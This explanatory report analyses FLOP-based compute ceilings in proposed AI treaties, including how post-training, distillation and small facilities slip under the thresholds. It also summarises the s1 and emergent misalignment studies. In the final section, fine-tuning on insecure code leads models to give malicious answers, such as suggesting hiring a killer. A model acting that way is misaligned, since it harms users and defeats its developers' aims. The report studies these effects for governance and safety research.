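# Low-compute experiments on frontier models under research ceilings measured in FLOP

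## What a compute ceiling counts, and what a trained model carries over

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some proposals to slow or halt AI development would ban training runs above some number of FLOP, or require permission for them. A research ceiling similarly limits the FLOP that one experiment may use. Many AI experiments, however, start from an existing model, and most of the computation behind their results took place before they began.

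The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months. A researcher who downloads the finished model and trains it further on a thousand worked examples needs perhaps sixteen chips for a few minutes. This further training uses about one four-millionth of the operations that went into the original, yet the resulting model keeps nearly everything the original learned. A regulator has to decide whether the ceiling covers only the further training or the original training as well, or whether another kind of limit would suit such work better.

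### Training a model and studying it

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict the next token. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and anyone who has one can continue training from that point, or study the model, without repeating the earlier training. A frontier checkpoint comes from a model at or near the highest capability of its time. DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model because DeepSeek put its checkpoints online for anyone to download. Other companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access.

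Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. Post-training is any training after that. In fine-tuning, the most familiar kind, the developer continues training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. A variant that uses less compute freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, called an adapter. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a scoring rule or a second model rewards them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high reward. DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 5,000 chip-hours, compared with 2,664,000 for pretraining.

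Other experiments leave the weights unchanged. While a model processes a text, its layers produce intermediate numbers called activations. Probing extracts information from the activations, often with a small classifier that learns to detect, for example, whether the model is processing a true or false statement. Ablation removes or alters a component of the model to see how its behaviour changes. The word can also mean, in an older sense, removing one part of the training method and training again. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes ablations of this older kind, on the training objective and on how the model distributes work among its parts. They take far more compute than switching off a component of a finished model, because each variant needs its own training run.

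### Counting the operations

Two rules of thumb convert all this into FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) derives them for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This processing, called a forward pass, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

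Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, since it has to calculate a correction for the weights themselves and also carry the error signal back to the layer before. The total comes to 6N per token. For D tokens:

Training: FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Forward pass only: FLOP ≈ 2 × N × D

Probing and the less compute-intensive kinds of ablation fall mostly under the second formula. Fine-tuning falls under the first, but adapters reduce the count. Frozen weights need no corrections of their own, so each takes about four operations per token instead of six, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Reinforcement learning uses the second formula while the model generates its attempts and the first while it learns from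 them.

N has to be the number of active parameters, and for DeepSeek-V3 this makes a large difference. The model is a mixture of experts: it contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion do any work on a given token. Its pretraining therefore cost about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Putting in all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much.

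The chip-hours provide a rough check on this estimate. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. That is about a third of the chip's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, and a sixth of its peak in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the run. Erben and colleagues cite figures of 20 to 60 per cent of peak for typical training runs, so the estimate is believable, though somewhat low for 8-bit work.

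The formulas leave out some computation, mainly a part that grows with the length of the texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple training formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent. Across 23 models, estimates from the formula and from hardware use differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size could matter to a developer just under a legal limit, but it hardly affects a comparison between pretraining and a small experiment.

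The experiment with a thousand examples shows why. Suppose that each example is a thousand tokens long and that the researcher trains an adapter on the set for five passes. That makes five million tokens and, at four operations per active parameter per token, about 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, running at 20 to 60 per cent of their 16-bit peak, would finish in one to four minutes, excluding the time to load the model. Running the thousand examples through the model once, to collect activations for a probe, would take a tenth as many FLOP.

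### Why cap FLOP at all

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty built around FLOP limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. They say they would prefer to limit what the resulting systems can do, but no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and once it is trained, a dangerous model may already exist.

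By contrast, anyone who knows the planned model size and amount of data can calculate a training run's FLOP before it starts. Outsiders can also check the figure. Erben and colleagues note that a company renting out the chips could estimate the size of a run from its own usage records, without seeing the customer's code or data. The legal text still has to specify some details that a rule of thumb can ignore. For instance, Scher and colleagues count either the operations in the format actually used or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

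The case for treating FLOP as a stand-in for capability rests on a regularity that Kaplan and colleagues found: a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, provided that the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. In their fit, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. But regulators care more about what a model can do than about its prediction error, and the evidence that Erben and colleagues review suggests that compute predicts average performance over many tasks only weakly, and performance on a single task unreliably. They cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent of its original training compute.

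The draft treaty limits experiments as well as finished products. Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even if nobody means to release the result. Experiments are included because capability grows with better algorithms as well as with more computation, and researchers find those algorithms largely by running experiments. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the legal limit would match one that had needed 81 times the limit when the treaty began. Single discoveries can bring faster gains, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2. They therefore add direct bans on certain kinds of research to the limit on each run.

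In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much a cap on experiments would slow the discovery of algorithms. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the FLOP used for the experiments in each original paper. A cap as low as the training compute of GPT-2 (2019) would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible amount of compute. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

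The cap in Barnett's study is a budget for each researcher or company over a period, for example 10^21 FLOP a month, whereas the treaty limits each run. Nobody can escape a budget by splitting one large experiment into twenty small ones. But his figures cover only pretraining methods, and they leave out the compute behind any earlier work on which a paper built. Including that compute may not change the total much for a paper that trains small models from scratch, but it makes up almost all the compute behind an experiment on someone else's finished model.

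### Inherited and new compute

Inherited compute is the FLOP already spent training the checkpoint an experiment starts from. New compute is the FLOP the experiment adds. For the adapter on DeepSeek-V3, pretraining alone contributes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of inherited compute, and the new compute is 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

In a similar real case, the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, took Llama 3.1 405B through several stages of post-training, including one in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which covers training on 150 million tokens and a forward pass over the same tokens by a frozen reference copy of the model. The inherited compute was about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 80,000 times as much. The stage raised the model's average score over many tests modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2,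 but Erben and colleagues caution that methods that use this little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that a regulator might consider dangerous.

They also describe an industry-wide version of this, in which developers stop pretraining new base models and keep improving old ones with low-compute post-training. Compute thresholds would then fail as an early warning. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when spending on training runs was still rising steeply. That is less reassuring for anyone drafting a strict ceiling, because developers in 2025 could afford larger pretraining runs and were legally allowed to do them. If a ceiling forbade such runs, the obvious way to make progress would be to improve existing checkpoints.

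Inherited compute is the compute used to train the weights a model starts from. A model fine-tuned from another fine-tuned model inherits the compute of every earlier stage, including the original pretraining. The definition excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments, as do DeepSeek's published training costs. It also excludes the compute used to train a different model whose outputs served as training data. DeepSeek-V3 acquired part of its reasoning skill this way, through distillation from a model in the company's DeepSeek-R1 series, and its total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP excludes the compute that produced that teacher model.

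The two quantities also require different evidence. An inspector can estimate new compute on the spot from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Estimating the compute that went into the starting checkpoint requires records from whoever trained it, and Erben and colleagues observe that most developers publish no detailed breakdown of their training compute.

Legislators could write a ceiling for such experiments in several ways. The simplest counts only new compute, so an experiment is lawful if it adds fewer operations than the limit, whatever model it starts from. Another applies the limit to the sum of inherited and new compute. A regulator could instead cap model size and forbid experiments on larger models, however little compute those experiments need. Or the law could control who may obtain and keep a frontier model's weights, instead of measuring what they do with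 them.

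## The draft superintelligence treaty of November 2025

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts only new compute, but its limit for training that starts from an existing model is a tenth of the limit for training a new one. It also restricts some kinds of research however little compute they need. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind the treaty, each with a veto. The Coalition Technical Body would monitor training and update the rules.

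Scher and colleagues call the thresholds best guesses that need further study. The agency's director could change one immediately if delay posed a security risk, but after thirty days the change would need the consent of both governments. The later and much shorter *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the same numbers.

### Limits on training

| FLOP used by the run | Pretraining a new model | Post-training, and any training of a model made before the treaty |
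|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Report, approval and monitoring | Ban |
| Above 10^24 | Ban | Ban |

Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the government concerned must send the agency a report that includes the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. During the run, the agency may ask for checkpoints, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

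These monitored runs may use only techniques on a whitelist that the agency maintains. This rule matters more to researchers than the ban at 10^23 FLOP does, because they cannot try a new training method above 10^22 FLOP until the agency approves it. The whitelist also helps inspectors detect forbidden research, since somebody must have developed any unfamiliar algorithm that appears in a declared run.

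The agency may grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe, unless one of the two governments objects. An exempt run may be allowed to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or may be presumed approved if it falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The clause omits the 10^23 FLOP limit, so a safety team that wanted to post-train an older model beyond it would have to rely on the agency's general power to make exceptions.

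### What the definitions cover

Under the draft's definition, a training run has to optimise a model's parameters, so running a finished model does not count, no matter how much compute it takes. Recording the model's activations or switching off one of its components does not count either. A probe needs a small trained classifier, but training it takes far less compute than any threshold in the draft.

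The same definition leaves out the compute that a teacher model uses to write training data. At two operations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek-V3 could write about 1.35 trillion tokens with 10^23 FLOP. If a developer then trained a new model on that text, only the new model's training would count towards a limit.

The draft defines post-training as any training run after a model's pretraining, and it also counts all training of a model created before the treaty took effect. Without that second rule, a company could resume pretraining an old checkpoint and claim the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP.

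Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for the separate limit. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. They think it is feasible to stop large modifications to these models, but not to stop people from using them. A rule that added inherited compute to new compute would have put all of these models over the limit before an experiment began, making even the adapter trained on a thousand examples illegal.

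The limit therefore depends on when a model was made and on the stage of training, but not on how much compute was already used to train it. A small language model from 2019 gets the same 10^23 FLOP of further training as DeepSeek-V3, although a developer could use up to 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a much better model from scratch.

The wording also covers more than the reason given for it justifies. It applies to post-training of new models and mentions older ones only as an example. With approval, a developer could spend 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a single pretraining run, but could not spend 2 × 10^23 on pretraining and 3 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning afterwards, even though the total is the same. The drafters could limit the definition to older models if those are all they want to restrict. If they also want to discourage heavy reinforcement learning on new models, the notes to the treaty should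 explain why.

Each of these limits applies to a single run. The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on one checkpoint, so it leaves open whether ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would together count as one unlawful run.

### How much training fits under the limits

Dividing a limit by the training cost per token gives the number of tokens it allows. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3:

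10^22 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 45 billion tokens

10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 450 billion tokens

The larger figure is about 3 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Training an adapter takes four operations per active parameter, which raises the two allowances to about 68 billion and 680 billion tokens. The experiment with a thousand examples used five million tokens, so a researcher could make it 13,000 times larger without having to report it.

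Established developers could also do substantial work without being monitored. If DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as they had during pretraining, the 5,000 chip-hours of post-training for DeepSeek-V3 took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the monitoring threshold. The company could therefore have turned its pretrained model into a finished product without telling the agency. The post-training stage that the Allen Institute applied to Llama 3.1 405B took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

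A FLOP limit is stricter for models with more active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters on every token, so 10^22 FLOP is enough to train it on only about 4 billion tokens, and 10^23 on about 41 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total but can be trained on eleven times as many tokens with the same compute, because it uses so few of its parameters on each token. The limit therefore favours mixture-of-experts models, although nothing in the draft suggests that the drafters intended this.

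The ban at 10^23 FLOP would stop a developer from continuing to pretrain an old model on trillions of tokens, and it would stop the largest reinforcement-learning runs, but it would not affect most fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 for the lower threshold partly because models trained from scratch at that scale had so far seemed harmless. That is a reasonable argument about new models, but it is little help in predicting what 10^22 FLOP can do to a model already trained with more than 10^24, and the draft applies the same threshold to both.

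### Research restricted by subject

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward" artificial superintelligence, or that would make the treaty harder to verify, however little compute the research uses. It is meant to draw a distinction that a FLOP count cannot, such as between training a model on a thousand examples to summarise medical notes and training it on a thousand examples that make it better at reasoning in general.

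The article lists methods for training general-purpose systems that would greatly increase capability or drastically cut the compute needed. It also lists methods for spreading training across scattered chips, training methods designed to evade the thresholds, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

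A division of the agency would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the researchers let the agency monitor and review it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and governments could not allow anyone to fund, host, teach or publish it. Checking compliance would depend heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because small experiments leave few physical traces.

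Article VIII restricts research that aims to cut the compute needed for a capable general model. Two researchers could each fine-tune the same DeepSeek-V3 checkpoint on a thousand examples, with the same compute and no need for approval of the training run, yet the article could treat them differently. A project to build a model that answers questions about a hospital's records is probably unrestricted. A project to test whether a few well-chosen examples can replace a long, compute-intensive course of reinforcement learning looks like the kind of research the article restricts.

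Somebody must judge an experiment by what it is likely to discover, which is at least as hard as predicting what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues chose FLOP limits for training because that prediction is hard. They also argue that numerical limits prevent disputes about the meaning of words, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", so it leaves room for the disputes that the numbers were supposed to prevent.

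Under the draft, researchers could ask the agency where the boundary lies, and the agency could move it as the field changed. Each country would also set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues point to American nuclear law, which treats information about the design of atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it and relies on officials to decide individual cases. The comparison is useful for obvious cases, such as a new training algorithm for general-purpose models, but less so for fine-tuning, where a method devised for one application often works for others.

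Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, defends research restrictions within the same kind of regime. He argues that governments would probably need some to restrain AI for more than a few months, though he leaves their exact scope open. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of between 3, the treaty's figure, and 60. A run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^23 today after about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. Nobody has shown that the same rates hold for post-training, but if they did, developers could soon use the unmonitored allowance to achieve what now takes a banned amount of compute.

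### Prompting and other uses of a finished model

The draft is least clear about research that improves a model's results without training it. A researcher might find a better way to word a prompt, or a procedure in which the model writes many answers and picks the best. These methods do not change the weights, so the training limits do not apply.

It is less clear whether Article VIII applies. The draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, to include model designs, data generation and post-training, but it excludes methods that leave the parameters unchanged, giving prompting as an example. This seems to exempt prompting research. However, Scher and colleagues write in their notes on Article VIII that the ban must cover advances in the algorithms used for inference (running a trained model). In a separate note, they write that a new prompting method could make an old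 model perform much better, and that the agency has reason to watch for this.

Article VIII does not use the defined term, so the exclusion of prompting has no direct effect there. Its list of restricted research mentions only methods for *training* general-purpose systems, which suggests that inference methods are unrestricted. But the list follows the word "includes", and the general clause before it covers any research that would materially advance towards superintelligence. An agency could therefore restrict work on inference algorithms without amending the treaty, depending on how strict it chose to be.

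The stricter reading fits the purpose of the treaty better. In a 2026 paper, Barnett describes running a model for longer as another way to increase its capabilities, besides training, and warns that governments might have to monitor inference if this made models dangerous. He would allow inference on existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. However, his definition of a dangerous model includes one that people could modify into a dangerous one. Allowing people to use and fine-tune existing models is therefore safe only if neither better inference methods nor 10^23 FLOP of further training would make any of them dangerous. This condition needs testing again for every strong model whose weights become public before a treaty takes effect.

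A drafter could remove most of the confusion by using the defined term in Article VIII, or by stating that the article also covers inference methods above some level of improvement. Until then, the article probably wouldn't cover a probing study that only explained how a model works, but it would be more likely to if the explanation also suggested a way to make the model more capable.

### Evidence that a cap is not enough

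Barnett's 2025 study supports adding research restrictions to the treaty's limits on training. In the study, a cap as low as GPT-2's training compute ruled out only about half of 36 pretraining innovations. The treaty's thresholds are higher than that cap and, by his estimates, would have stopped few of the innovations.

| Total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper | Number of innovations |
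|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 |
| Measurable, but below 10^22 | 15 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 5 |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 7 |
| Above 10^24 | 0 |

Two thirds of the papers stayed below the threshold for monitoring, and none reached the one for the ban on new training. The treaty would have been even more permissive than the table suggests, because Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper while the treaty limits each run separately. All the experiments for the transformer, the most important item on the list, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, or 1/250 of 10^22 FLOP.

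The nine innovations that needed negligible compute, a quarter of the list, are mostly faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Because the results are mathematically identical, the inventors could check them with a few passes through the network instead of training a whole model. Some still needed hundreds of chips at once to show that a method worked at scale, so a cap on the number of chips might have stopped some of this work. A cap on FLOP would not have.

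However, Barnett also found that among innovations with measurable compute, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level could then slow progress. But the growth took place while leading companies had plenty of compute. As Barnett points out, researchers under a cap would have good reason to run smaller experiments and abandon failures sooner.

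The study is only indirect evidence about experiments on existing models, since it covers no post-training methods. Barnett thinks such methods may need less compute to develop, because post-training has generally used much less compute than pretraining, but he notes that the growing use of reinforcement learning could change this. If post-training methods do currently need less, the treaty's limits would allow even more post-training research than pretraining research.

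The study doesn't count compute used in earlier work. One example is grouped-query attention, a change that makes a model cheaper to run. Its inventors trained their models from existing checkpoints, and Barnett estimates that their experiments used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. A regulator who also counted the compute used to produce those checkpoints would get a higher figure and might place the research in a different band.

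Published papers omit most failed experiments, so the research used more compute than estimated. But the researchers were not trying to save compute, so they could probably have managed with less. Barnett also could not include the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have needed larger experiments. The main finding still holds, because the estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor before the treaty's thresholds blocked most of the list.

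### Other treaty drafts

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four give numerical thresholds: the MIRI draft, a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025).

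| Draft | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Separate rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None |

Only the MIRI draft bans post-training above a fixed amount of compute. Under any of the other three drafts, if the limit counted only new compute, a developer could use almost 10^25 FLOP to post-train DeepSeek-V3 before a ban or a compute-based licence applied. That is almost three times the compute of the model's original pretraining. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits but do not discuss whether each draft would add a checkpoint's earlier training to the total.

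Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for a modification that makes an existing model more capable, whatever compute it used. This rule could cover a small fine-tuning run that greatly improves a dangerous ability, whereas the MIRI draft's training limits would not. But the developer would have to know before training whether the model would improve, or apply for a licence after the improved model existed.

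A low limit is also harder to enforce, because a violator needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if nobody is trying to hide it. A facility with 100 such chips fits in a twelve-metre container and has no distinctive features visible from outside. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training, those 100 chips would need almost four months to reach the 10^24 limit for new models, but only twelve days to pass the 10^23 limit for post-training. Even the sixteen chips that the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility could pass the post-training limit in about ten weeks, if the model fitted in their memory.

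## Fine-tuning on small datasets: s1 and emergent misalignment

The draft treaty would leave most fine-tuning unrestricted, so a regulator needs to know how much a small fine-tuning run can change a model. Two experiments from 2025 showed that the change can be large. In one, fine-tuning on a thousand examples made an ordinary open-weight model strong at competition mathematics. In the other, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of faulty code led a well-behaved model to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

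### A reasoning model from a thousand examples

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI popularized the approach with its o1 models in 2024 but did not publish its method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already pretrained and fine-tuned to follow instructions.

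The s1 dataset began as 59,029 questions from sixteen sources. Most were mathematics problems, but some came from science olympiads and 182 came from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics. The researchers sent every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and saved its answer and its reasoning, known as a trace.

s1 then cut the collection to 1,000 questions. It first removed badly formatted items and any question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, or a 7-billion-parameter version of it, could already answer. From the 24,496 questions left, it drew a sample that covered about fifty fields and favoured long reasoning traces. The answers did not have to be right, and an automatic grader accepted only 53.6 per cent of the final set. The aim was to teach the model how to reason through a problem, which a trace can show even if its final answer is wrong.

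The training was ordinary fine-tuning. The model went through the thousand examples five times, learning to predict each token of the traces and answers, which took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips. Muennighoff and colleagues then added a technique they call budget forcing, which needs no training. When the model is about to stop thinking, the software blocks the stop signal and inserts the word "Wait", and the model often goes back and corrects itself.

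| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American school students, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at doctoral level. Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems solved from 8 to 15, and budget forcing added two more. This is the largest gain on the three tests, but AIME is also the noisiest because it has only 30 problems. The improvement on MATH500 is smaller but is measured on many more questions. On GPQA Diamond, s1 scored well below o1-preview, so the thousand examples did not make it as good as OpenAI's model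 in general.

Choosing the examples carefully saved a lot of compute. Training on all 59,000 examples in the collection took 394 chip-hours instead of seven, and the resulting AIME score of 53.3 was statistically indistinguishable from the score with the chosen thousand. Training on a random thousand from the same collection brought the score to only 36.7.

### The compute behind s1

The thousand examples contain 4.7 million tokens, so five passes make 23.5 million. If the run updated all the weights, its new compute was about

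6 × (32 × 10^9) × (23.5 × 10^6) ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen of them could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^19 in 26 minutes. Real runs fall well short of this peak, so 10^19 FLOP is a generous round estimate.

Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, which puts the inherited compute at

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

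This is about 350,000 times the new compute. The treaty counts only new compute, so s1 would stay a thousand times below the monitoring threshold. Even the comparison run on all 59,000 examples used only about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, judging by its chip-hours.

Other proposals for counting fine-tuning would also miss s1. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that American rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos chose that level because they estimate that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by about 2 per cent at roughly that point. The s1 run used about 0.0003 per cent of the original training compute. The paper acknowledges that fine-tuning can have much larger effects on narrow tasks, and competition mathematics appears to be one of them.

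### What the teacher model contributed

The s1 model was also distilled from Gemini, which generated every trace in its training data, so s1 benefits from Gemini's training as well as from its own starting weights. Google has not published Gemini's size or training compute, so outsiders could not include that compute in s1's total even if the law required it.

The draft treaty would not count the compute used to produce the traces, which was probably more than the training used. Gemini wrote about 3,600 tokens of reasoning for each of the 59,029 questions, or about 210 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a teacher the same size as the student would have used three times the compute of the fine-tuning run.

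A follow-up experiment shows how much the teacher matters. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with new ones from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and trained the same base model in the same way on the same thousand questions. Without budget forcing, the score rose from 50.0 to 56.7 on AIME 2024 and from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME 2025. Traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave worse results than those from DeepSeek-R1. Because s1 and its successor shared a base model and training procedure, a FLOP count that ignores the teacher would be nearly the same for both.

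At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the EU's AI Act nor the American executive order then in force specified whether a developer had to count the reuse of a teacher model that fell below the legal threshold. They recommended that regulators allow for the possibility that reusing a model reduces the compute a developer needs by up to about ten times. That correction may work for large models near a threshold, but multiplying s1's new compute by ten still gives only 10^20 FLOP.

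Counting the teacher's whole training compute would cause the opposite problem. A model trained on a few pages of Gemini's output would be counted as having used all of Gemini's training compute. It would also be hard to decide which models count as teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped to shape the training set for s1 by grading the answers used to discard easy questions and sorting the rest by subject, but it wrote none of the traces. A law would have to distinguish writing examples from choosing them, and inspectors would need records of both.

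Developers can also combine finished models. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes methods for merging models that different people have fine-tuned from the same base. One group might train a model on a language and another on a task, and the merged model could then perform the task in that language. A per-run limit would count each group's run separately. A regulator who added up the full totals of both parent models would count their shared pretraining twice. Chan and colleagues call merging speculative at the scale of the strongest models, so for now it is a smaller gap in compute limits than distillation.

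### Emergent misalignment

In a study later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers contrary to its developers' aims, to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when a user complained about her husband, the retrained model suggested hiring a killer.

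Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It also appeared in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Colombian report on their paper, gives a rate of 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o.

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o, so the FLOP used in the main experiment can't be estimated, but a rough estimate is possible for the version that used an open-weight model. If the average example had 500 tokens and the researchers trained an adapter in a single pass, the run took about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for s1. A regulator who looked only at new compute would have no reason to notice the run.

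These percentages depend heavily on the questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 between questions, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The effect was usually strongest on a small set of questions from the original study. In most of their runs, misalignment also grew as the model learned the narrow training data better. A rate of 20 per cent therefore applies to a particular amount of training and list of questions, and is not the share of all conversations that would go wrong. Zhang and colleagues also note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless.

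*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) found the effect with other kinds of training data, after reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples reversed it. Realigning a model can therefore take as little compute as misaligning it, so a compute ceiling low enough to prevent one would probably prevent the other.

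### Whether such research needs a large model

A limit on model size would hinder research on emergent misalignment very little if researchers could study it equally well in small models. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Fine-tuning on insecure code had often made models answer incoherently, so the researchers built new datasets on other subjects, including risky financial advice.

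*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares thirteen models fine-tuned on the original insecure code and finds that larger ones generally became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and strongest in DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters). The paper also cites an experiment with medical data in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family.

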